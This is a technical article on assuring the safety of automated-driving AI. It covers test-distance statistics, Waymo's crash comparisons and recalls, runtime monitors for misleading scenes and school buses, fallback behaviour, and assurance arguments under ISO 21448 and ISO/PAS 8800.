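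The formula in ISO 21448 corresponds to a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible before the test. A Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero, so a clean test reaches the target sooner. This reduction in testing requires no extra evidence, which is a reason to distrust it. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn experience with earlier systems into a better one.

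Sequential testing has a similar drawback. At 99% confidence, it can shorten the minimum distance only if the developer accepts about a 92% or greater chance that a system better than the limit will fail the test. Its practical advantage is that testing can continue after an event without invalidating the result.

The researchers found, in ratings they call subjective, that all ten methods have important shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing.

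### Changes to the model

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Developers often change learned models, and a better average can hide new errors. Suppose an old detector and a retrained one each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 images. If they share only 60 of those errors, the new detector fails on 40 images that the old one handled correctly.

In the Waymo school-bus case, a change elsewhere in the system, a new prediction method, was enough to bring out the behaviour. The first known event came soon after the release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September 2025. The fleet had driven its earlier miles with software that did not yet have the problem, so those miles could not have revealed it.

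Frequent software releases limit what road evidence can prove about any one release. If a fleet drives ten million kilometres a month and receives new software every month, a month with no events still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 0.3 events per million kilometres for that release. Waymo's published human benchmark for crashes with serious injuries is lower, at 0.21 per million miles, or about 0.13 per million kilometres, so a month without any such crash could not show that the release was better than human drivers.

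Discarding all earlier evidence after every small update would also be unreasonable, since most of the software and its behaviour may be unchanged. But it is hard to show which evidence still applies. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or functionality can change behaviour significantly, and they found no standard method for deciding how much weight to give old results.

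### What large fleets show

The strongest evidence for testing comes from driverless cars already on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with no one behind the wheel in five areas of the United States. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drive most.

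| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than in the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes with injuries were only 48% less frequent. Needless braking would tend to cause front-to-rear crashes, although the published totals do not separate it from other causes.

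Waymo produced the figures itself, but other researchers can reproduce them from public data. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes but not for the time of day. Neither its data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reached a broadly similar result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall and 81% below it for injury crashes. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The other companies did not publish their mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates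 for them.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the areas studied. They also show that rare failures have not come close to cancelling out this benefit so far.

Crash totals are much weaker evidence about any particular trigger than about overall safety. Suppose a car meets a misleading scene once per million miles and always responds wrongly, with one wrong response in 1,000 injuring someone. Waymo's fleet would have responded wrongly about 271 times and caused an expected 0.27 injury crashes, which nobody could detect among the roughly 180 from all causes. Even a more dangerous trigger could remain hidden. At the human benchmark rate, the fleet would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over this distance, but it had about three. If one trigger had caused five more, the fleet's rate would still have been 86%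 below the benchmark.

The overall injury crash rate is an upper limit on the rate from any single trigger, because it includes crashes from all causes. But it is an average over every mile, so it does not limit the danger to children at a bus stop once a car starts to pass, or to a person whose street contains the misleading scene. The mileage also spans many software releases, so only part of it is evidence about the current one.

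Waymo's recalls illustrate the difference between average and particular risk. In addition to the school-bus recall, the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they could drive onto flooded roads. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reported that an empty car had entered an untraversable flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a potentially untraversable flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Slowing is a reasonable response to standing water, but not if the car then drives into a flood. The recall covered the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so a new generation does not necessarily remove an old weakness.

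In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another recall of 3,871 driving systems whose software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. Since the crash comparison covers surface streets, it provides no evidence about this problem.

Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough, using other evidence as well as the comparison. It does not present the comparison as proof that they are.

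### Replay and targeted simulation

Replay addresses part of the problem of change. Developers feed recorded sensor data into a new version of the software and compare its outputs with the old version's. A million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h is 20,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 computers could replay at normal speed in 20 hours. The scenes are real, and developers can reuse them all for the next release.

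Road users in a recording do not react to the new software, so if it brakes earlier than the old version did, the car behind still moves as it was recorded. Hardware changes are harder to handle, because a sensor with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded something else. Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system for converting existing recordings into what new sensors would have detected, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of how it works.

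Simulation is particularly useful once engineers know what to test. ISO 21448 allows them to calculate the rate of hazardous behaviour from how often the triggering condition $T$ occurs and how often the car then fails:

$$E[HB] = P(HB \mid T)\, E[T]$$

Suppose a car meets a certain condition once per million kilometres. If it handles 300 simulated encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per encounter is about 1%. Hazardous behaviour from this condition should then occur no more than once per 100 million kilometres. Showing this on the road would take about 300 million kilometres without such a failure. The frequency of the condition is also an estimate, and if that estimate has 95% confidence too, the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

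The saving is enormous, but it depends on a realistic simulator and on encounters that vary as they would in traffic. According to Betschinske and colleagues, current models of sensors and surroundings still limit this approach. Closed-track tests use real sensors and can repeat a rare event, but the surroundings are much simpler than those on a public road.

A total of simulated miles is far less informative. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that such totals have little value unless developers also explain how the miles correspond to real driving and which situations they included. It concludes that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, even over very many miles. That conclusion is a little too strong for estimates of overall risk, which require a random sample. It is more convincing for particular triggers, because a random sample will rarely contain them and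 a simulator cannot generate an advertisement that nobody has modelled.

### Where more tests would help

More testing addresses rarity more directly than it addresses the other gaps. Driving more kilometres tightens the bound on the overall failure rate, and targeted tests tighten the bound for a known condition much faster. Both methods still require an oracle that can detect the failure.

Testing more combinations helps only with attributes that developers have already listed. They could test three-way combinations of the attributes most likely to interact, such as the stop arm, a waiting vehicle and a free lane. If an attribute or relation is missing, such as a sign being printed on a board, they need to improve the specification.

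Repeating the old tests on every release would close much of the gap that changes create, at least for scenes developers have recorded or can simulate. It would have been enough for the school buses only if those tests included a stopped bus, a car that seemed to be in the way and a check on whether it stayed put.

Running more tests does not narrow the oracle gap. Developers have to decide which outputs are acceptable, then label the data or write the check to match. This can also make old tests more useful. Once developers have a rule about stop arms, they can apply it to every school-bus encounter the fleet has recorded, including many that earlier checks counted as successes. The recordings would show how the older software behaved, and replaying them with the current version would give a first indication of whether it still tries to pass the bus.

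## What can catch such an output while the vehicle is driving?

Testing will not reveal every misleading scene, so driving systems can also include runtime monitors, which check a model's inputs or outputs during the drive. The errors a monitor can catch depend on the information it uses. The table compares four kinds of check on two familiar errors: stopping for a stop sign printed on an advertisement, and driving past a school bus with its stop arm out.

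| Check | Information it uses | Stopping for the printed sign | Passing the school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and uncertainty | The model and its input | Usually no alarm | No alarm if the bus looks familiar |
| Agreement | Other sensors or models | No alarm if they all report a sign | No alarm if none of them reports stop arms |
| Plausibility | Maps, physics, earlier frames | A map can show that no sign belongs there | A map does not show buses |
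| Limits on the manoeuvre | Positions and speeds of other road users | Permits the stop | Permits passing if nobody is in the way |

### Novelty and uncertainty

An out-of-distribution detector cannot separate misleading scenes from ordinary ones if both have the same novelty scores. In the driving simulations described earlier, scenes with printed stop signs had nearly the same scores as ordinary scenes.

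A general-purpose model that describes the scene might do better than a score, but it has to recognise what matters for driving. Ronecker and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an anomaly monitor. It classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, explaining that the sign was an important safety reminder. It flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but the reason it gave was that the truck was out of line. An alarm raised for a mistaken reason could easily lead to an inappropriate response.

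Patel and Jung found in their lidar study that an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition may not meet its target in another. Developers could set a separate threshold for rain, but the car would need a reliable rain signal, and errors in that signal would add to the risk. A single threshold for near and far objects needs no such signal, but it discards more correct detections of nearby cars.

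Even a perfect estimate of the model's confidence would not show whether an action is safe. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of runtime checks, Or (2026) makes the formal claim that a high probability under the model does not imply that the action is safe to carry out. Or, who heads a company called STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s that needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If a pallet blocks part of the robot's view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, it should not proceed, however confident the planner is.

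### Agreement between sensors and models

A second sensor helps most when it measures something different. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. But sensors only partly duplicate each other, so *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not just by the number of sensors. Radar and lidar can confirm that a board stands beside the road, but usually only a camera can read it, so a car with five cameras, a radar and a lidar may still have only one kind of evidence about what the board says.

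Comparing the outputs of different models can also reveal errors. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often several detectors were wrong about the same object in the CARLA simulator. It counted both missed objects and false detections, and averaged the results over the images.

| Arrangement | Objects that every version got wrong |
|---|---|
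| One detector (YOLOv8n) | 19.4% |
| The same detector with five camera positions | 9.7% |
| Two similar detectors (YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n) | 15.6% |
| Two different detectors (FCOS and SSD) | 7.1% |
| Five different detectors | 4.4% |

The two similar detectors had an average error rate of about 20%. Both were wrong about the same object almost four times as often as the roughly 4% expected if their errors were independent. The two different detectors had nearly the same average error rate but shared fewer than half as many errors. Variety in design clearly helps, though even these two were wrong together almost twice as often as expected with independent errors.

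Errors of context may be harder to remove this way. Detectors that learned from similar labels are all likely to report the stop sign pictured on an advertisement, and as Elhafsi and colleagues point out, such detections are arguably correct. Their agreement then confirms only that the picture looks like a stop sign. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly recommends using different sensing principles to reduce common causes of performance insufficiencies in sensors, but notes that developers cannot eliminate these causes entirely.

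Disagreement between sources is more informative, but the car still has to work out which one is right. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) calls this the core problem that redundancy leaves unsolved, and proposes two monitors alongside an independent perception path that may use no AI. Nagao and Machida's results show how hard the choice can be. At least one of their four detectors was right for 95% of objects, but the best of three voting rules achieved a mean average precision of only 0.61, compared with 0.59 for the best single detector.

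Voting can also remove real objects. In Patel and Jung's study, the detections that passed the three-out-of-four vote matched 86% of annotated cars in KITTI but only 40% in nuScenes. The nuScenes count included distant and barely visible cars, and the networks tested on it had received about half the usual training.

### Maps, physics and time

A map is useful because it does not depend on what the camera currently shows. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million scenes with a stop sign show a sign printed on an advertisement. Suppose the map lists every permanent sign, but 2,000 of the real signs are temporary ones at roadworks, which it does not list. A check against the map flags all 1,000 advertisements and the 2,000 temporary signs. One in three flagged scenes is an advertisement, compared with one in 1,000 scenes before the check.

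Without the map, driving on was the better choice only if a needless stop was more than 999 times as harmful as missing a real sign. For a flagged scene, that factor falls to two. One independent source therefore helps a lot, but a car that ignored every unmapped sign would drive past 2,000 real ones. The flag is a better reason to slow down and look for cones or workers than to dismiss the sign. Out-of-date maps would make the result worse, and a map does not help with a school bus.

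Physical plausibility checks have a similar limit. They reject impossible outputs, but many inadmissible outputs are physically possible. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, a neural network that estimates the sine and cosine of an electric motor's rotor angle. The squares of the two outputs should add up to one, so a monitor can reject any pair whose squares do not. But the sine and cosine of a wrong angle also pass this check.

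Checks over time can catch a detector losing an object that is still in the scene. In the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured values should change over time, and software translates it into a small monitoring program that runs beside the AI model. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested FAME with a pedestrian detector in CARLA. Their rule required that, while an object classified as a pedestrian was within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car, the detector report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

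The test had 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs without giving any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (94%, 95% confidence interval about 79% to 99%). In one run, low sun hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a tracked person had vanished at close range.

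Yang and Wang largely defined failure by the same rule that the monitor checks, so the detection rate mainly shows that the software follows its specification. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule begins with "if the object is a pedestrian", so it did not apply to the mislabelled pedestrians and the monitor reported no violation. Engineers had written the rule separately from the model, but it still relied on the model's output to determine whether an object was a pedestrian.

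Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the AI must never label a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it contains the true identity of every object. A car on the road lacks that information, so it needs other evidence, for instance that the supposed statue is walking.

### Limits on the manoeuvre

Some monitors restrict what the car may do, regardless of how the model reached its decision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a well-known example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS defines five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

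For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum following distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car is assumed to brake no harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Without the last term, this is the formula that the SPIDER test robot used for a stationary object.

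Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². These values are only illustrative. Then

$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{10} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 44.4 \text{ metres}$$

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has one second to respond and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, meaning the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would grow to 69.4 metres, and normal traffic could hardly flow.

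The proof assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. If perception misses the car in front, the rule can't be applied to it. If perception measures a stationary car as moving at 20 m/s, the rule permits a gap 25 metres too short. If it detects a stationary car 60 metres ahead where there is only a picture of one, the rule requires the vehicle to brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception errors with redundant sensing. They aim for a one-in-a-billion probability of a fatal accident per hour, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could support that target. So little data is enough only if the subsystems fail independently, and the earlier example of redundant channels showed that even a few shared errors can make joint failures far more common.

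A conservative monitor can allow for some perception error by checking the action against every plausible state of the surroundings. In Or's formulation, the action passes only if

$$\max_{s \in U}\ \max_k\ c_k(a,s) \le 0$$

where $a$ here is the proposed action, $U$ is the set of plausible states and each $c_k$ is a safety constraint, with a positive value meaning a violation. This works well when perception places a car within a few metres of its true position. It offers no protection when the true state is missing from $U$, for example when perception is certain that a pedestrian is a statue and assumes that it will stay put.

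Even with perfect perception, a following-distance rule would permit both errors in the table at the start of this section. The rear car must keep a safe distance, so a car that brakes for an advertisement still complies if it brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. A car can also keep a safe distance from everyone while passing a school bus illegally.

### Commands that are safe here but wrong for the journey

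A car can avoid every collision and still be in the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a simple highway simulator. Each journey had required checkpoints, a goal, restricted zones and a fuel budget. They corrupted the planner's commands so that the car would skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its budget.

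Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts the effect of each command over several future steps. It accepts the command only if the predicted states satisfy both the usual safety limits, such as distance and time to collision, and the conditions for completing the journey. Otherwise, the car keeps to its lane and slows down. They compared this monitor with others in 108 simulated runs per method.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
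|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 50 |
| Switch to a backup controller for local safety (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30 |
| Safety and mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitors that checked only local safety detected no mission faults. Low sensitivity does not explain this, since ORCA intervened about 50 times per run. A car can skip a checkpoint without coming close to anything, so a monitor that uses only distances and collision times would not reject the command. Only the monitors that received the journey's requirements detected commands that were locally safe but wrong for the journey.

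The monitor in the fourth row applied the right rule and detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than without a monitor, because the monitor often intervened too late.

The large improvement came under favourable conditions. The monitor was built to find the kinds of faults that occurred, and it had a correct list of checkpoints and zones. On a real road, a restricted zone could represent a closed freeway section, but someone would have to add the closure to the list in time.

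### Comparing the action with what the scene requires

Nobody can list every requirement in advance, so some researchers use a general-purpose model to infer what a scene requires. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, built a monitor that judges the car's action together with the scene. A novelty score for the scene alone would be the same whether the car correctly drove past a printed image of a stop sign or wrongly braked for it.

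The monitor first gives a vision-language model a short video clip that ends before the decisive action, and the model outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The model then receives a description of what the car did and compares it with its earlier answer under a fixed rule. If that answer was "continue" but the car stopped, the monitor reports an anomaly.

Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips, of which 110 showed wrong behaviour. It caught 85 of these (77%) and wrongly flagged 15 of the 125 normal clips (12%). The same model judging the video in a single step caught 59 and wrongly flagged nine.

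When the first step produced an acceptable expectation, the comparison in the second step was right in 180 of 181 clips. Most errors came from working out what the scene required, especially when the vehicle needed to react. In a version with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for an advertisement, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an unusual hazard, such as a fire hose across the road.

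Some of the success also came from people describing the misleading context in advance, in a prompt that told the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. In the single-step version, this instruction raised accuracy from 62% to 75%, though the researchers had chosen its wording from more than 30 candidates using the same clips. Further training on some kinds of scene evidently gave limited help with others. Accuracy was about 73% on kinds of scene left out of that training, compared with 94% on new clips from the kinds included.

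The monitor is not yet fit for use in a moving car. The version with hand-marked times took a median of 47 seconds per clip, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel about 700 metres. The monitor also evaluates completed actions, whereas a car would have to check the planned path before following it. Faster models may reduce the delay enough, and Adejumo and colleagues mention monitoring planned paths as a possible extension.

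### What false alarms cost

A monitor's mistakes can also injure people, because needless braking is a hazard. Suppose a monitor checks the model ten times a second and wrongly triggers hard braking in one check out of a million. It would cause a false alarm about every 28 hours, or every 1,400 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. That is more than 1,400 times the rate allowed by the acceptance criterion in the earlier braking example, which was one needless braking event per two million kilometres.

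Published tests are far too small to rule out such rates. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.6% per run. If each run had lasted a minute, the result would still be compatible with two false alarms an hour. Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. The 12% false-alarm rate in Adejumo and colleagues' study comes from deliberately confusing scenes, so it is probably too high for ordinary roads. But each clip lasts only about five seconds, so even a much lower rate per clip could mean several false alarms an hour.

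A monitor can raise fewer false alarms if its limits vary with the driving situation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six types of driving scene, so a monitor that used it everywhere would intervene needlessly in those four.

A safety layer can reduce harsh braking as well as collisions. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based check to a learned planner, with a fallback path for cases where the planned one would leave the road or hit something. In simulation, collisions fell by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. Passive behaviour rose by 29.5% because the car drove more cautiously. The benefits outweigh this drawback in most traffic, although a car that hesitates too long can confuse or obstruct other drivers.

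*The Safety Shell* (2023) found that interventions based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) required braking at 8 m/s² in its simulations, and that the car could not keep driving in tests where an object stayed in front of it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the responses RSS requires can be quite harsh by measures other than safety, such as comfort.

### When stopping is the wrong response

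After an alarm, the car must switch to a safer behavior. If it cannot safely continue, engineers often plan for it to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. Yang and Wang describe a controlled emergency stop as one option. The car can also switch to a backup system, or slow down and leave a larger gap.

Stopping is a sensible default when a sensor has failed on a quiet street, but not when the error is itself a needless stop. If a monitor correctly detects that the car is braking for an advertisement on a freeway, and its only fallback is to stop, stopping creates the same hazard as the original error. Stopping is also the wrong response on a railway crossing or in rising floodwater, where the car needs to get clear. Pulling over is not always safer either, as the Cruise collision showed.

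A fallback therefore needs its own check and must start while a safe option remains. In Tsai and Hariri's study, 30 runs failed despite the full monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of local safety, such as a loss of safe distance. Dense traffic contributed to 21. Earlier detection would help in some of these cases, but slowing down in the same lane was evidently not enough in many.

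Several independent planners can give the vehicle more options, provided they do not all misperceive the road in the same way. *The Safety Shell* compared architectures with parallel channels, each with its own model of the surroundings. When a simulated weakness affected the first two channels, designs with only those two had more collisions. A third channel clearly helped, even though its abilities were limited.

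### An independent statement of what is admissible

No monitor has direct access to $A(x,c)$, the set of admissible outputs defined earlier. It has to use an approximation, $\hat{A}(z)$, based on whatever evidence $z$ it receives, and raise an alarm when the output $y$ falls outside it:

$$y \notin \hat{A}(z)$$

Both the rule behind $\hat{A}$ and the evidence $z$ need to be partly independent of the model. If a monitor learns its rule from the same labels as the detector, it may accept the same printed signs. FAME had a separate rule but took the label "pedestrian" from the detector, so one wrong label disabled the check. Anything that observes the same road probably can't be completely independent, but a map, a different kind of sensor or a written traffic rule can each supply information the model lacks.

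The statement also has to lead to action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each monitored condition. For a stopped school bus, the entries might be:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No school bus ahead is displaying its stop signals |
| Signal and update rate | A separate detector for the arm and red lights, ten times a second |
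| Threshold | Either signal detected in three of the last ten frames |
| Response and deadline | Stop before reaching the bus, and stay stopped |
| Authority to resolve the alarm | The detector and a remote operator must both confirm that the signals are off |

The last entry would have mattered in the January 2026 incident in Austin, where one mistaken answer from a remote agent was enough to send the car past the bus. Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. If dirt covers the camera used to detect the stop arm, for example, the car could treat every stopped school bus as active until the view is clear. The car would then sometimes wait for a bus that is merely parked, a delay the designers can weigh openly because the rule is written down.

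## How is the remaining risk argued, watched and regulated?

Some risk remains after analysis, testing and monitoring, and someone has to decide whether the car may go on the road with it. Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers this decision. By then, developers have estimated the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They evaluate whether the function has achieved SOTIF and recommend whether to release it.

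Measurement alone cannot settle the matter, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Developers can estimate how often a car brakes for nothing, but deciding how often is too often takes a social judgement. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles behind such judgements:

- Globally at least as good: the new system is, overall, no more dangerous than what it replaces.
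- Positive risk balance: the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- As low as reasonably practicable: developers reduce the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- Minimal endogenous mortality: the system adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

A function can meet one of these principles and fail another. Suppose it prevents ten collisions a year and causes one by stopping for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. The risk balance is clearly positive, but the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable if a cheap map check would have prevented that collision.

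### An argument for a sign detector

Developers justify the recommendation with an assurance argument, made up of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For a whole vehicle, this is usually called a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Developers break the top claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check.

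Here is a short argument that a car's stop-sign detector rarely makes it stop needlessly. The last column shows what happens if nobody has thought of printed signs.

| Claim | Evidence | Reasoning | If printed signs are not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developers have listed every important cause of false detections | Safety analysis, expert review, past incidents | Several different methods would have found any important cause | False |
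| 2. The test data represent each listed cause | Image counts, label checks | The images resemble what the car will encounter | Still true |
| 3. The detector makes few errors under each listed cause | Test results with confidence limits | The labels are correct | Still true |
| 4. Few of those errors make the car stop | Simulated false detections | The simulator is realistic | Still true |
| Conclusion: needless stops stay below the limit | Claims 1 to 4 | The listed causes account for nearly all the risk | No longer follows |

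A contextual trigger missing from the list makes the argument fail at claim 1, even if all the evidence for the other three claims is sound. An auditor who checked only the test reports would find nothing wrong.

The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let $f_i$ be how often the car meets condition $i$ per million kilometres, $p_i$ the probability that it then stops needlessly, and $L$ the developers' list. The rate of needless stops is

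$$R = \sum_{i \in L} f_i p_i + \sum_{j \notin L} f_j p_j$$

Tests of listed conditions estimate only the first sum. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows 0.5 needless stops per million kilometres, as in the earlier braking example, and the tests give 0.2 for the first sum. If the car also encounters one printed sign per million kilometres and always stops for it, the total is 1.2, more than twice the limit. Halving every error rate in the tests would lower the total only to 1.1.

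A long drive on public roads does not depend on the list, so it can provide evidence about the second sum. At 1.2 needless stops per million kilometres, the chance of completing the six-million-kilometre validation drive without a needless stop is below 0.1%. But the drive provides this evidence only if the route includes such advertisements and the reviewers count a smooth stop in front of one as a mistake.

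### Numbers and qualitative arguments

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800, on assurance arguments for AI systems, has a section on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. The sign detector needs both. A numerical target suits claim 3, because tests can measure errors under a listed condition. Claim 1 needs a mostly qualitative argument, for instance that analysts with different methods and backgrounds have stopped finding new conditions. A good average score cannot replace that argument, because it covers only scenes that somebody has already chosen and labelled.

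Even where numbers are available, developers need reasoning to connect them. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a loop in which developers give each AI requirement a measurable target, estimate the resulting risk for the whole vehicle, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. Their example limit is one undesired event per million kilometres. For the software that checks whether a car is on a motorway, they require at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours.

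Software that classified the road five times a second would make 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The stricter of the two figures allows one error in that time, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Even then, the whole vehicle would meet its limit only if no more than one error in 1,000 led to an undesired event. Showing this requires evidence about drivers and roads, because accuracy scores don't measure how often errors lead to such events.

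If the measured risk is too high, developers might raise the software's confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, though confident errors would still pass.

Statistics can support part of claim 1. Suppose engineers trace 50 needless stops to their causes, and ten of those causes occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, puts the chance that the next stop will have a new cause at about 10/50, or 20%. A developer with that result could hardly say the list of causes was complete. A much lower figure would be encouraging, but it would cover only the kinds of event that someone had recorded.

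### After release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase, including what manufacturers should observe and how they should evaluate and resolve problems. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 extends this to AI systems, with sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining.

Manufacturers can watch for crashes, hard braking, driver takeovers and complaints. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, separates lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, such as near misses. The researchers tested two measures on SHRP2, a collection of recorded everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Neither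 measure would reliably detect a car slowly passing a stopped school bus.

A field event becomes a known triggering condition in several steps. For a needless stop at an advertisement, they might be:

1. The car records the stop, or a passenger reports it.
2. Engineers trace it to the sign detector and replay the scene with the printed sign removed. If the car now drives on, they have probably found the trigger.
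3. They add printed signs to the list of known hazardous scenarios, which moves the condition from Area 3 to Area 2, and correct claim 1 in the assurance argument.
4. They estimate how often the fleet meets such signs. If the risk is too high, they restrict the function or add a map check until they have a better remedy.
5. They correct the labels and the specification, retrain the detector, and test it again.

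Priyadershi and colleagues derive similar needs from the two standards. They say an investigation has to locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, determine whether the trigger was already known, and help update the assurance argument. The update matters because the retrained detector may recognise printed signs while the argument still relies on the same faulty search for causes.

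Retraining a model produces a new system, even if the surrounding code stays the same. According to a paper on vehicle AI summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road. Each retrained version needs new verification, validation and assessment, and reaches cars through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation.

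It is not settled how much of this work outside authorities should repeat. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, in which regulators would oversee a company's processes for data, training and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, companies would then not need a new approval for each model update. That could get urgent corrections to cars sooner. But the behaviour behind Waymo's school-bus recall had appeared with a software update, so each new version needs its own evidence, whoever examines it.

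### Mistakes that never reach the log

A wrong output that looks ordinary may raise no alarm, and the car may keep no record of it. Suppose a fleet saves sensor data only when a car brakes harder than 4 m/s². A car that brakes at 2 m/s² for a printed image of a stop sign, as it would for a real sign, saves nothing. Its detector was confident and no monitor intervened. After 100 such stops the log is still empty, and an engineer could mistake that for evidence of safety.

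A driving model's written explanations do not solve this problem. When Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed their driving clips, the action named in the explanation changed in 10% of cases with motion blur and 21% with extra brightness. A system that saved data only when the stated action changed would have skipped most of the disturbed clips, though the path may have barely changed in many of them.

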